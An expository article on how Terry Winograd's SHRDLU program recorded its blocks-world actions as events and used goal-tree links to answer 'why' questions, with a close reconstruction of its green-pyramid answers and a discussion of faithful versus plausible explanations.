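# How SHRDLU remembered its actions and explained them

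## SHRDLU, its blocks world and the idea of a goal tree

SHRDLU is a computer program for understanding natural language that Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1968 and 1970. A person typed English sentences at a terminal, and the program typed replies and moved toy blocks around in a simulated scene on a display screen. It could carry out commands, answer questions about the scene, and answer questions about whether, when, how and why it had done something earlier.

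Those last answers raise the question of what makes a program's account of its own behaviour true, which people now also ask about much larger AI systems. SHRDLU is a convenient place to begin because it is small, its world contains only a few objects, and Winograd published enough of its procedures for a reader to compare an answer with the steps that came before it.

The program was Winograd's doctoral work in mathematics, under Seymour Papert. According to *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971), the revised version of his thesis, he wrote it in LISP, a programming language suited to symbols rather than numbers, and ran it on a PDP-10, a large shared computer, with a DEC 340 graphic display. (On his later web page, *SHRDLU*, he writes that the display was on a PDP-6.) With a vocabulary of 200 words and a fairly complex scene, the program filled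 about 80,000 words of memory and took 5 to 20 seconds to respond to a sentence. In the thesis, SHRDLU is the name of the simulated robot. Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, used it for the whole program, as people have done since.

### The blocks world

SHRDLU controlled a simulated robot. Winograd was interested in language, and he picked a subject small enough for the program to hold nearly everything relevant to it. The scene consisted of a table, a box, some blocks and pyramids, and a single hand that could pick things up. The sample conversation in the thesis involves five blocks and three pyramids, coloured red, green or blue.

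The physics is crude. Every object has a position on a grid that runs from 0 to 1200 in each of three directions, and no object ever rotates. An object rests on whatever lies directly beneath its centre of gravity, so Winograd noted that the program could not recognise that a simple bridge has any support. The hand works like a magnet. It moves to the centre of an object's top surface and switches on, and it can hold one object at a time. The only lowest-level actions are moving the hand, grasping and letting go. Stacking blocks, clearing a surface and putting things in the box are combinations of these three.

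The program stored its description of the scene as short statements, which Winograd called assertions. Examples are that B1 is a block, that B1 is red, and that B1 supports the pyramid B2. The program had the full description from the start, so it did not have to perceive the scene. When the hand moved an object, the program erased the assertions that were no longer true and added new ones. The assertions about objects' positions therefore described only the present, and the program needed another record to answer questions about the past.

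### Goals, subgoals and theorems

Winograd wrote the program's knowledge of this world in Micro-Planner, which he built with Gerald Sussman and Eugene Charniak as a cut-down version of Carl Hewitt's programming language Planner. In most programming languages of the time, the programmer had to name the procedure to run next. In Micro-Planner, the programmer could instead state a goal, which described something to find true or make true, such as "the top of block B1 is clear". The system first searched the assertions. If one matched, the goal had already succeeded. Otherwise, the system looked for a theorem that could achieve the goal.

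A theorem in Micro-Planner is a procedure that achieves or proves a goal of a given form, and has little to do with the theorems of mathematics. The system can find theorems by matching their stated results against the current goal, so a programmer can add a new one without rewriting the others. The programmer can also recommend particular theorems, and Winograd usually did. Most theorems set up further goals as they run, and these are subgoals of the original goal.

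If the goal is to grasp block B1 while the hand is holding another block, B2, and a small pyramid, B3, is standing on B1, the theorem for grasping first checks that B1 is something the hand can pick up. It then checks whether the hand is holding something else. It is, so the theorem sets up the subgoal of getting rid of B2. The theorem for getting rid of things first tries the subgoal of putting B2 on the table, which requires finding an empty space and moving the hand. Once the hand is empty, the grasping theorem sets up its next subgoal, clearing the top of B1. The theorem for clearing repeatedly looks for anything resting on B1 and gets rid of it, until nothing is left. The hand can then move to B1.

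Laid out with each subgoal beneath the goal it serves, the work looks like this:

```
grasp B1
├── get rid of B2 (already in the hand)
│   └── put B2 on the table
│       ├── find an empty space
│       └── place B2 there
│           ├── move the hand
│           └── let go
├── clear the top of B1
│   └── get rid of B3 (standing on B1)
│       └── put B3 on the table
│           ├── find an empty space
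│           └── place B3 there
│               ├── grasp B3
│               ├── move the hand
│               └── let go
└── move the hand to the top of B1
```

This structure is a goal tree, which Winograd called a "subgoal tree". Grasping appears in it twice because the program has to grasp B3 to clear B1, so the theorem for grasping runs a second time during its first run. The two runs don't interfere with each other, because each has its own object and its own place in the tree.

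Going down a goal tree from any goal leads to the means of achieving it, and going up leads to its purpose. Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, used nearly the same example to show how the program could answer "why" questions. If a person asks why it put B2 on the table, the program goes up to the goal that called for that action and replies that it was to get rid of B2. If the person then asks why it got rid of B2, the program goes up one more step and replies that it was to grasp B1. (In practice it would describe B1 by size, shape and colour, since the person does not know the internal labels.) To answer such questions after the work is over, the program has to keep some of the tree, so it stored selected goals as it completed them, in records that Winograd called events.

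### Backtracking

Theorems often involve a choice between alternatives. When a goal fails, Micro-Planner returns to the most recent choice, undoes what followed from it and tries the next alternative. This is backtracking, which Winograd called "backup". In his example, which is not from the blocks world, the system has assertions that Turing and Socrates are human and that Socrates is Greek, and a theorem that anything human is fallible. Asked for a fallible Greek, the system may try Turing first and prove him fallible, but fail to show that he is Greek. It then goes back to the choice of Turing, picks Socrates instead and succeeds.

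The same thing happens with blocks. If the program plans to put an object on the table where it would obstruct a later step, the failure passes back to the theorem for getting rid of things, which tries another place. The program plans the entire action before the hand moves, and backtracking deletes abandoned movements from the plan, so the person at the screen sees only the moves that remain.

### Answers about the past

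In the thesis's sample conversation, the person asks the program to stack up both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid, and to do this the program has to remove a small green pyramid from the little red cube. Several commands later, the person asks whether it had touched any pyramid before a certain later move, and the program replies, "Yes, the green one." The person then asks when it picked that pyramid up. When the person next asks why, the program replies, "To get rid of it." Near the end of the conversation, the person names the biggest block "superblock" and immediately asks whether the program has picked up superblock since they began. The program says yes, though it picked up the block before the block had that name.

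In a comment beside the answer about getting rid of the pyramid, Winograd wrote that the system has "some understanding of its own motives" because it keeps track of selected parts of the goal tree. In the abstract of his thesis, he also credited the program with "a simple model of its own mentality". The five-word reply is weak evidence for such large claims, because a program that printed "To get rid of it" whenever anybody asked why it had picked something up would have given the same answer at this point in the conversation.

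In his 1974 lectures, Winograd warned that the surface appearance of a program's output "can be deceptive", and gave the example of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation of a psychiatrist. ELIZA matches what a person types against a few patterns and returns the person's words in a new sentence. If someone types that they are very lonely, it returns a question about how long they have been very lonely, which sounds attentive. But it responds to "I am therefore I think" with a question about how long they have been therefore they think. The program treats both inputs the same way, and the reader supplies the sympathy in the first reply.

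### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers who study explanations of AI systems now distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on how to evaluate explanations of language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the degree that people find it convincing, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the reasoning process that led to the system's decision. As far as they know, the use of "faithful" in this sense goes back to 1985, well after SHRDLU, but the distinction applies unchanged to Winograd's program. The answer "To get rid of it" is plausible in either of the two programs imagined above, but it can be faithful only in the one where a goal of getting rid of the pyramid led to picking it up.

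An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, because plausibility depends on what the listener expects a reason to sound like, while faithfulness depends on what happened inside the system, which the listener usually cannot see. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a model that makes a decision and a separate component, trained on explanations people wrote, that writes a sentence explaining it. The component learns to produce sentences that people accept, but nothing in its training ties those sentences to how the model decided. They consider explanations that are plausible but unfaithful especially dangerous. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying explanation sensible, and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

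People do this too. In a discussion of everyday confabulation, *Stranger than Fiction* recounts a well-known experiment by Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson. Participants in what looked like a consumer survey chose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They tended to choose the rightmost pair, but when the experimenters asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. According to *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, they cited the knit, elasticity and sheerness, and denied that position had influenced them. Those are good reasons for choosing stockings, but they could not explain a preference among identical pairs.

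People's accounts of their choices are not always of this sort. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports studies in which people who had made choices, for instance between homes to rent, gave more accurate descriptions of how they had chosen than outside observers did. The observers were also fairly accurate, though, so an account can be right even when the person giving it has no direct view of the process. Similarly, even a correct explanation from a program may be a good guess.

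The vocabulary is still used for today's language models. *State over Tokens* (2025) applies it to the reasoning text that these models write before an answer, which may set out a valid path to the solution without corresponding to the computation that produced it. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests of faithfulness. These tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

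SHRDLU is easier to examine than a neural network because Winograd's theorems are short procedures in a language that people can read, and a patient reader can follow the goal of grasping B1 down to the movements of the hand. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in evaluating faithfulness, because a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation, but this applies better to neural networks than to SHRDLU. They also warn that when designers call a system inherently interpretable, the claim still needs checking. Since any explanation leaves something out, they would rather ask how faithful it is than whether it is perfectly faithful. SHRDLU's explanations drew on only selected parts of the goal tree. How faithful "To get rid of it" was as an answer depends on what the program stored when it moved the green pyramid, and on whether the reply came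 from that record.

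## How SHRDLU recorded its actions

SHRDLU named each event it stored and recorded what it had done, when it had started and finished, and which larger goal the action served. Winograd explains the mechanism in a few pages of his thesis, and an appendix contains some of the theorems that used it.

### What an event contained

To put block B1 on block B2, the program sets up the goal `(#PUTON :B1 :B2)`. The # marks a concept and the colon marks a particular object. After achieving the goal, the program adds the assertion `(#PUTON E1 :B1 :B2)` to the same store that holds facts such as B1 being red. E1 is the event's name. Winograd's programs choose these names from the series E1, E2 and so on, and other statements can use them to refer to the events.

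The event name also prevents the record of a past action from satisfying a new command. In Micro-Planner, a goal can succeed by matching an assertion, without any theorem running. Baumgart (1972), in *Micro Planner Alternate Reference Manual*, writes that the language's best trick is "to make process look like memory". If SHRDLU had recorded picking up B1 as `(#PICKUP :B1)`, the next command to pick up B1 would have matched the old record and succeeded without the hand moving. But Micro-Planner matches a goal only against assertions with the same number of items, so a record that includes an event name cannot satisfy a command that lacks one. A question can still find the record by using a goal with a blank where the event name goes.

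SHRDLU stored the rest of the information on the property list of the event's name. In LISP, any symbol can have a list of named properties, and an event's properties include START, END and WHY. The code in the appendix also uses a TYPE property, which holds the kind of action, such as #PUTON. The program kept the names of all its events on the event list, a variable called EVENTLIST.

WHY records the reason for an event. Its value is the name of the event for the nearest recorded goal above this one in the goal tree. If the goal came directly from the part of the program that interprets English, WHY instead holds a special symbol, which Winograd explains as "because you asked me to". The program stored reasons as pointers and put a reason into English only when somebody asked for it.

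### MEMORY and MEMOREND

Two LISP functions, MEMORY and MEMOREND, recorded SHRDLU's actions as events. A theorem that was meant to leave an event ran MEMORY near its beginning and MEMOREND at its end. MEMORY recorded the starting time and made the theorem the reason for any subgoals it later set up. MEMOREND created the event and filled in its details.

A single call at the end would not have been enough, because the inner parts of a task finish before the outer ones. Suppose the program gets rid of a pyramid by putting it on the table. It finishes putting the pyramid on the table while it is still getting rid of it, and the WHY of the finished event has to name the unfinished one. The thesis says that MEMOREND combines an event's name with its goal statement, but the program must have picked the name before the subgoals began.

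Because MEMOREND comes last, a theorem that fails partway through never reaches it and leaves no event. The event list therefore contains only goals that the program achieved.

A theorem can also succeed and then have its work undone when a later step fails and the program backtracks. Micro-Planner removes assertions made since the choice it returns to, so the assertion for the event should disappear. But the event's name may have stayed on the event list. The appendix leaves out the definitions of MEMORY and MEMOREND, but another theorem there adds a name to the list with LISP's ordinary assignment command, which Micro-Planner does not undo. If MEMORY did the same, the list would have collected names of abandoned events. This would probably have done little harm, since the other theorem also checks for a matching assertion before it uses an event from the list.

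### The clock

The times came from a clock that started at 0 and went up by one whenever any motion occurred. It did not measure duration, since long and short moves each counted as one and the clock did not advance between motions. It was enough to show whether one action came before, after or during another.

The theorems ran during planning, before the hand moved, so MEMORY and MEMOREND read the clock then. The clock must have advanced as the program added each motion to its plan. If it had advanced only when the hand moved, all the start and end times recorded within one command would have been identical.

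Strictly speaking, an event recorded that planning had succeeded. In the simulation this makes no difference, since the hand always does what the plan requires. Winograd noted that the program could in theory send the same instructions to a physical robot. If a physical hand had dropped the block, the program would still have recorded an event for the failed move, unless someone had added a way to check.

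### The theorem for picking something up

TC-PICKUP, a theorem in the appendix for picking up an object, includes the recording steps. It is short because the theorem for grasping handles most of the task.

| Part of the theorem | What it does |
|---|---|
| `(DEFTHEOREM TC-PICKUP` | Names the theorem. Winograd used the prefix TC for theorems that achieve goals. |
| `(THCONSE (X (WHY (EV)) EV)` | Lists the variables: X for the object, WHY for the reason and EV for the name of the event. |
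| `(#PICKUP $?X)` | States the goal that the theorem achieves. If the goal is to pick up B1, X takes the value B1. |
| `(MEMORY)` | Notes the starting time and makes this event the reason for the subgoals that follow. |
| `(THGOAL (#GRASP $?X) (THUSE TC-GRASP))` | Sets up the subgoal of grasping the object and recommends a theorem for it. If something is standing on the object, the program clears it away during this step. |
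| `(THGOAL (#RAISEHAND) (THNODB) (THUSE TC-RAISEHAND))` | Sets up the subgoal of raising the hand. THNODB makes Micro-Planner skip the search through its assertions and go straight to the theorem. |
| `(MEMOREND (#PICKUP $?EV $?X))` | Creates the event, with the event's name and the object filled in. |

The theorem would pick up blocks just as well without MEMORY, MEMOREND and the variables WHY and EV. The recording steps are mixed in with the steps that pick up the block, so the program reaches MEMOREND only after the grasping and raising steps.

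But Winograd chose what MEMOREND wrote, as another theorem in the appendix, TC-MAKESPACE, shows. SHRDLU had two ways to achieve the goal #FINDSPACE, which was to find space on a surface. TC-FINDSPACE looked for an empty area that was large enough. If there was none, TC-MAKESPACE got rid of objects one at a time, looking for space again after each. TC-MAKESPACE recorded its event as #MAKESPACE, which describes what it did better than the goal's name does. The event included the surface, but not the object that needed the room or how much room it needed.

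Micro-Planner did not check these descriptions. If Winograd had typed #STACKUP in the last line of TC-PICKUP, the program would have picked up blocks correctly but recorded that it had stacked them. The timing and the reason link came from the run itself, but the description was accurate only if the programmer had labelled the theorem correctly.

### How the reason reached the event

TC-PICKUP doesn't include a reason for picking something up, so the reason has to come from whatever called it. The second line of the listing suggests how. Baumgart explains that an entry in a theorem's list of variables can be a name alone, which leaves the variable without a starting value, or a name paired with a starting value. X and EV are names alone, but WHY is paired with `(EV)`, which in LISP is a call to a function that has the same name as the variable EV.

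Winograd left this function out of the appendix too, along with the program's other auxiliary LISP functions, which he offered to supply on request. But the order of the variables gives a good idea of what it did. Micro-Planner keeps the values of variables on a stack, and when one theorem calls another, the new theorem's variables go on top. WHY comes before EV in the list, so the new theorem does not yet have its own EV when the program works out the starting value of WHY. The topmost EV on the stack therefore belongs to a theorem higher in the goal tree. The function seems to fetch that value, the name of the event in progress there. The new theorem then gets its own EV, which holds the name of its event, and the theorems below it can find that name in the same way.

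Baumgart's manual also suggests why Winograd needed a function here. Micro-Planner and LISP each store their own values for variables. In Baumgart's example, X is white in one and red in the other. If Winograd had written just EV as the starting value, he would probably have got the LISP value instead of the one he wanted.

On this reading, a theorem that left no event had no EV to add to the stack, so the theorems below it found the EV of the closest theorem above that had one. The program therefore did not have to search for the nearest recorded goal. This result matches Winograd's description of the reason as the nearest remembered event up the tree.

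The same theorem could also have different reasons on different occasions. The program might get rid of a block because the hand had to be empty, because the block was standing on something the program wanted to grasp, or because it was taking up space. The program used the same theorem each time, but the reason link depended on which theorem had called it.

The listing may not match the program exactly. Winograd wrote that it shows parts of the program as he used it to generate the sample conversation. But Dave McDonald, his first research student at MIT, recalls in *SHRDLU resurrection* (2002) that Winograd patched the assembly code directly in the rush before the thesis defence and never copied the changes back into his LISP source.

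Later copies of the code can't resolve this question. In *SHRDLU Source Code?* (Jones, 2024), a discussion among people who run old PDP-10 software, Eric Swenson describes getting the surviving source code from MIT to work again. Winograd told him that Stu Card had completely rewritten SHRDLU in 1971 or 1972, and Swenson concluded that his copy dated from after the rewrite. Even with parts missing, the thesis is better evidence for the original program than this later code.

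### Which goals left events

Winograd wrote that the system kept track of larger goals, such as #PUTON and #STACKUP, but not detailed steps like #MOVEHAND. It remembered every #PUTON. The program listings show that it also recorded #PICKUP and #MAKESPACE. One listing includes a search for #GET-RID-OF events, so the program must have recorded those too. The thesis does not give a complete list.

Winograd gives his general reason for leaving things out when he discusses facts about the scene. He had to decide which relations were useful enough to take up space in the store of assertions, and which the program should work out from simpler information when it needed them. The program stored which object supported which, because it often used this to decide how to move things, but not which of two blocks was taller, since it could compare their heights at any time.

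Winograd treated picking things up in the same way. The program recorded a #PICKUP when it was the top-level goal, as when the person asked it to pick up a block, but not when it picked something up in the course of other work. TC-PICKUP contains no test for whether it is at the top level, and it doesn't seem to need one. In his simplified theorems, the theorem that places an object somewhere grasps it and moves the hand without setting up a #PICKUP goal, so TC-PICKUP doesn't run. Winograd kept no record of these pickups because the program could deduce them later, since it must have picked up any block that it put somewhere.

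He gives no separate reason for #MOVEHAND, but he says that the language programs could not call it because they had no way to specify exact coordinates in English. A person could not ask the program to move its hand to a particular point, and the program lacked the words to describe such a movement in an answer.

### The motion record

SHRDLU also kept a motion record. Each time an object moved, the program recorded the object's name, the time and the new location. This was enough to work out where any object had been at any earlier time.

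The motion record contained no goals or reasons. The notes for a modern port, also titled *SHRDLU*, include a transcript that gives an idea of what such a record leaves out. When the person types a command to pick up a big red block, the program prints that it is moving its hand to a point in space, grasping block B7, moving to another point and letting go. In the thesis's starting scene, B7 is a green block standing on a large red one, so the program is clearing the red block in order to pick it up. The printed movements don't include this reason, though a reader who knows the scene can guess it.

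### One command worked through

In the thesis's starting scene, a green pyramid, B2, stands on a red block, B1. A red pyramid, B5, stands elsewhere, and the hand is empty. Suppose the person asks the program to put B5 on B1, but B2 leaves no room for it. Suppose also that the clock starts at 0 and advances by one with each movement of the hand, but not when the hand grasps or lets go.

The goal tree below leaves out any goal the program could settle by looking up an assertion. The names on the right mark the goals that the program recorded as events.

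```
put B5 on B1                                  E1
├── find space on B1, by making space         E2
│   ├── get rid of B2                         E3
│   │   └── put B2 on the table               E4
│   │       ├── find space on the table
│   │       └── place B2 there
│   │           ├── grasp B2
│   │           │   └── move the hand to B2
│   │           ├── move the hand to the table
│   │           └── let go
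│   └── find space on B1 again
└── place B5 there
    ├── grasp B5
    │   └── move the hand to B5
    ├── move the hand to B1
    └── let go
```

The program moves its hand to B2 at time 1 and to the table at time 2. It then reaches B5 at time 3 and sets it down at time 4. The events would be as follows.

| Event | Assertion | Start | End | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | `(#PUTON E1 :B5 :B1)` | 0 | 4 | the person asked |
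| E2 | `(#MAKESPACE E2 :B1)` | 0 | 2 | E1 |
| E3 | `(#GET-RID-OF E3 :B2)` | 0 | 2 | E2 |
| E4 | `(#PUTON E4 :B2 :TABLE)` | 0 | 2 | E3 |

Four of the sixteen goals in the tree produce events. The thesis includes only a simplified version of the theorem for grasping, and if the full version also called MEMORY, the table would have two more rows. The event names follow the order in which the goals began, but the program completes the events in reverse, from E4 to E1.

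E2, E3 and E4 have the same times, so their times don't show which was done to accomplish which. Only the reason links show that the program put B2 on the table to get rid of it, and got rid of it to make space.

The motion record has two entries. B2 went to a place on the table at time 2, and B5 went to the top of B1 at time 4. Times 1 and 3 have no entries because the hand was travelling empty.

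Suppose the person had instead typed two commands, first to put B2 on the table and then to put B5 on B1. The hand could have made the same movements at the same times, and the motion record would have been identical. But the event list would have contained only two events, one for each command, and the reason for both would have been that the person asked.

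## Five answers to "why": the green pyramid

In the sample conversation in Winograd's thesis, the person asks SHRDLU five "why" questions in a row, starting with why it had picked up a small green pyramid. Each reply gives a larger purpose than the one before. Using the theorems printed elsewhere in the thesis, a reader can check these replies against the goal tree that must have led to them.

The pyramid had been in the way when the person asked for a stack of three blocks. The program had chosen a large green cube with nothing on it and put it on the large red block. The little red cube was to go on top, but the pyramid was standing on it.

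Nine exchanges after that request, the person asks when the program picked up the pyramid. It replies that it did so while it was stacking up the three blocks. The person types "Why?", and the program replies, "To get rid of it." The person asks why it did that, and it replies, "To clean off the red cube." The person asks why it cleaned off that cube, and it replies, "To put it on a large green cube." The person asks why again, and the program replies that it did that to stack up the three blocks. When the person asks "why" for the fifth time, the program replies, "Because you asked me to."

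### The goals between the pyramid and the request

The thesis's simplified theorems and its table of what each command does are enough to reconstruct the goals that led from the request to the pyramid. In the conversation's starting data, the pyramid is B2, the little red cube is B1, the large red block is B6 and the green cube that went into the stack is B7.

To finish the stack, the program had to put B1 on B7. The theorem for this finds a space and then sets up a #PUT goal, to place the object at exact coordinates. To place B1, the program had to grasp it, which first required clearing its top. That meant getting rid of B2, the green pyramid, by putting it on the table. Moving the pyramid required a second #PUT and a second #GRASP.

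The rows of the table start with the pyramid and go up, in the same direction as the person's questions. This assumes there was room for the pyramid on the tabletop.

| Goal | What it means | The program's reply |
|---|---|---|
| `(#GRASP :B2)` | Take hold of the green pyramid | |
| `(#PUT :B2 ...)` | Place the pyramid at exact coordinates | |
| `(#PUTON :B2 :TABLE)` | Put the pyramid on the table | |
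| `(#GET-RID-OF :B2)` | Get rid of the pyramid | "To get rid of it" |
| `(#CLEARTOP :B1)` | Clear the top of the red cube | "To clean off the red cube" |
| `(#GRASP :B1)` | Take hold of the red cube | |
| `(#PUT :B1 ...)` | Place the red cube at exact coordinates | |
| `(#PUTON :B1 :B7)` | Put the red cube on the green cube | "To put it on a large green cube" |
| `(#STACKUP (:B1 :B6 :B7))` | Stack the three blocks | "To stack up" the three blocks |
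| The person's request | | "Because you asked me to" |

The answers leave out five of the nine goals. Two are #PUT goals and two are #GRASP goals, and the program seems to have recorded no events for either type. If it had recorded grasping the red cube, it would have given that as its reason for cleaning off the cube. So even the full theorem for grasping apparently left no event. The program must have recorded #CLEARTOP, though, because it gave cleaning off the cube as a reason.

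The fifth goal left out is putting the pyramid on the table. Winograd writes that the system remembered every #PUTON, so there should have been an event for this one. A person going up the goal tree from the pyramid would reach this goal before the goal of getting rid of the pyramid, so the first answer should have been "To put it on the table" and the second "To get rid of it". The program skipped this step because of how it found the event for picking up the pyramid.

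The answer about stacking also differs from the request. The person had asked for either a green cube or a pyramid, but the answer lists the red cube, a large red block and a large green cube. Winograd comments that the program remembers what it did, not how the person worded the request. The language programs had already chosen the three blocks when they set up the #STACKUP goal, so the event contained only those blocks. The event's reason was the special symbol for a request, which the program turned into a fixed phrase.

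### A pickup worked out afterwards

The program had not recorded picking up the pyramid, since this was not a top-level goal. To answer "When did you pick it up?", it had to find out from other events that a pickup had taken place. The theorem TCTE-PICKUP does this. (The prefix TCTE marks a theorem for goals that include both a time and an event name.) It works as follows:

1. It looks for a stored #PICKUP event that involves the object and fits the time in the question.
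2. If there is none, it goes through the event list, looking for a #PUTON or #GET-RID-OF event at the right time.
3. It checks the assertion for that event to make sure that the object in question is the one the program moved.
4. It makes a new event name, with #PICKUP as its type and the event it has just found as its reason.
5. It adds the name to the event list and stores an assertion that the program picked up the object.

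The program keeps the resulting inferred event and can use it directly to answer a later question about the same pickup. When the person typed "Why?", the program already had an event for picking up the pyramid, linked to the reason for it, which was getting rid of the pyramid.

The program made this link to answer a question, but it had made the links above it while planning the stack. This difference matters when judging how faithful "To get rid of it" was.

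### Why the answer skipped the table

Two events met the theorem's conditions: getting rid of the pyramid, and putting it on the table to do so. Both involved B2 and would have had the same start and end times. TCTE-PICKUP uses whichever it reaches first.

The order of the event list could explain the choice. TCTE-PICKUP puts each new name at the front of the list. If MEMOREND, the function that completes an event, did the same, the latest event to finish would have been at the front. The program finished putting the pyramid on the table just before it finished getting rid of it, so the search would have reached #GET-RID-OF first, which fits the program's answer.

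If MEMORY, which runs at the start of a theorem, had added the names, their order would have been reversed, and the program would have found #PUTON first and replied, "To put it on the table." The five-word answer is therefore some evidence that the program added names to the list only when events were complete. If so, a theorem that failed partway through left no name on the list.

The program had picked up the green pyramid twice by this point. A few commands after the program built the stack, the person had asked it to put the littlest pyramid on the little cube, which meant picking the same pyramid up again. "When did you pick it up?" could refer to either occasion. The program answered about the earlier one, although a search through the whole list from the front would have reached the later one first.

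The previous question may explain this. The person had asked whether the program had touched any pyramid before it put the green one on the little cube, and that time limit excluded the second pickup. The thesis doesn't include the theorem for touching. If the theorem worked by looking for pickups, it would have created the inferred event for the first pickup then, and TCTE-PICKUP would have found that event when the person asked "when". The program might also have carried the time limit over to the "when" question. Either would produce the printed answer.

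### The time of the inferred event

An inferred event also needs a start and end time. These lines of TCTE-PICKUP set them:

```
(PUTPROP $?EV
   (PUTPROP $?EV (GET $?EVENT (QUOTE END)) (QUOTE START))
   (QUOTE END))
```

EV is the new event and EVENT is the larger one that the theorem found. PUTPROP is a LISP function that stores a property's value and returns that value. The inner call stores the larger event's end time as the new event's start time. The outer call then stores the same number as the new event's end time.

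As printed, the theorem therefore dates the pickup to the end of the larger event. Suppose the program begins getting rid of the pyramid at time 0, the hand reaches the pyramid at time 1, and the pyramid arrives on the table at time 2. The inferred pickup would start and end at time 2. If the program then used the motion record to work out where the pyramid was at the pickup, it would conclude that the pyramid was on the table instead of on the red cube.

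The start time of the larger event would often have been a worse choice. For example, the #PUTON that put the red cube on the green one started before the program cleared away the pyramid, which it had to do before it could grasp the cube. In the simplified theorems, the hand makes only one movement between grasping an object and putting it down, so the end time is about one tick of the clock too late. Winograd may have chosen the end time for this reason, though he doesn't explain the choice. The error made no difference in the conversation, because the end time for getting rid of the pyramid still fell well within the period when the program was stacking blocks.

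### How well the listing fits the conversation

TCTE-PICKUP does not quite match its description in the thesis. The description gives #PUTON and #PUTIN (the goal of putting something in the box) as examples of the events the theorem searches, but the printed theorem accepts only #PUTON and #GET-RID-OF.

This affects another answer near the end of the conversation, where the person names the biggest block "superblock" and the program says that it has picked superblock up. Superblock appears to be the blue block, which the program had moved only once, to put it in the box. Under the printed theorem, a #PUTIN event is not enough to infer a pickup. The program that produced the conversation may have used a different version of the theorem, or it may have recorded putting things in the box as #PUTON, since the two goals differ mainly in how the program looks for space.

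A mismatch like this also raises the question of whether the conversation took place as printed. Eric Swenson, who got the surviving source code running again, had similar doubts about TWDEMO, a demonstration program that plays back a script of commands, replies and block movements without running SHRDLU. He wondered whether the script showed an imagined conversation. In the discussion started by Jones, Swenson reports asking Winograd, who told him that SHRDLU had processed all the commands and produced all the responses. Winograd added that the script might combine several sessions and that he might have fixed bugs between them.

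If the thesis conversation was produced the same way, the five "why" answers are real output, but they may have come from a different version of the program than the answer about superblock. Swenson's running copy, which dates from after the rewrite, gave exactly the scripted reply to most of the inputs he tried.

*SHRDLU resurrection* describes another modern version, a port by university students, that accepts the request for a stack only if the person leaves out "will you please". Even then, its display shows only two blocks stacked.

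### What "why", "it" and "that" referred to

To follow a reason link, the program first had to work out which event the person meant. Only one of the five questions described an action. The first was just "Why?", and the other three were "Why did you do that?"

When "it" refers to an object, as in "When did you pick it up?", a part of the program called SMIT looks for objects the person could mean. If "it" appeared earlier in the same sentence or in the previous one, SMIT keeps the same meaning. Otherwise, SMIT scores each candidate for plausibility. The subject of the previous sentence scores higher than its grammatical object, and the main focus of the sentence gets an extra 200 points. Winograd called these values "fairly arbitrary but hopefully useful".

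"Do it" and "do that" refer to events. The program saves the main event of each sentence the person types and the events in its own replies. Winograd's rule is that "it" refers to the event the speaker mentioned most recently, while "that" refers to the event anyone mentioned most recently. In his example, a person asks why the program picked up a ball and learns that it was to build a stack. If the person then asks, "How did you do it?", the question is about picking up the ball. "How did you do that?" would be about building the stack.

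This rule let the person in the sample conversation move up the goal tree. After the program said "To get rid of it", the question "Why did you do that?" was about getting rid of the pyramid, so the program gave the next reason up. If the person had asked "Why did you do it?", the question would have been about picking up the pyramid, and the program would have repeated its answer.

The bare "Why?" seems to have worked more like "it". The program took the question to be about picking up the pyramid, the event in the person's earlier question. The last event mentioned was actually the stacking, because the program had just said that it picked up the pyramid while it was stacking blocks. If "Why?" had referred to the stacking, the reply would have been "Because you asked me to", which would have told the person nothing about the pyramid.

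The third question was "Why did you clean off that cube?" Here "that" modifies "cube", and the phrase refers to the cube mentioned most recently. Since the person described the action, the program had to interpret "clean off" as #CLEARTOP and look for a stored #CLEARTOP event involving B1. "Why did you do that?" would have led to the same event, because the program had just given cleaning off the cube as its reason.

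### How an event became an English phrase

Once the program had the event, it followed the reason link and described the larger event in English. Winograd had it reply in phrases because people seldom answer questions in full sentences.

Each type of event had a small program for describing it. The one for #PUTON was:

```
(APPEND (VBFIX (QUOTE PUT)) OBJ1 (QUOTE (ON)) OBJ2)
```

APPEND joins the parts in order. VBFIX puts the verb into the form the question requires, "to put" after "why" and "putting" after "how". OBJ1 and OBJ2 are English descriptions of the two objects. For the event of putting B1 on B7, the result was "To put it on a large green cube."

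With a two-word verb such as "pick up", an object's description usually comes after both words, but a pronoun has to go between them. The program made a special check for this, so that it would produce "to pick it up" and not "to pick up it".

To describe an object, the program began with a basic noun such as "block" or "pyramid" and added colour and size as needed. It used "cube" for a block with equal sides. If the description fitted only one object, the program put "the" in front. The scene had one red cube and two large green ones, so the answers refer to "the red cube" but "a large green cube". There was also only one large red block, but the program called it "a large red block" instead of "the large red block", so the actual check must have been less thorough than the thesis suggests.

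The program also had four rules for using "it" in a reply, and two of them account for the pronouns in these answers. One of them let the program call an object "it" if the person had done so in the previous question and the current question did not contain the word. The person had asked, "When did you pick it up?" and then "Why?", so the program replied, "To get rid of it."

The program could also use "it" for the first object in a reply if the previous reply mentioned only that object. "To clean off the red cube" mentions one object, so the next answer could begin "To put it". That answer mentions two objects, the red cube and a green cube, so the program had to describe the red cube in full again in the answer about stacking.

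None of these choices affected the reason. The event for getting rid of the pyramid contained only the type of action, the event's name and B2. At the start of a conversation, with no earlier "it" to refer back to, the program would have produced "To get rid of the green pyramid" from the same event.

### NLI-GO's four months on one "Why?"

More than fifty years later, van Bergen (2022), in *Processing SHRDLU demo sentence "Why?" with NLI-GO*, described how he got NLI-GO, his program for using a database in ordinary language, to give the first of these answers. He was extending the program by recreating SHRDLU's sample conversation one exchange at a time, and this exchange took him four months.

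NLI-GO stores its actions much as SHRDLU did, but with a `parent_event` link in place of the reason link. It follows this link to answer a "why" question. Van Bergen notes that an ordinary relational database, which stores information in tables, would be enough to store actions this way.

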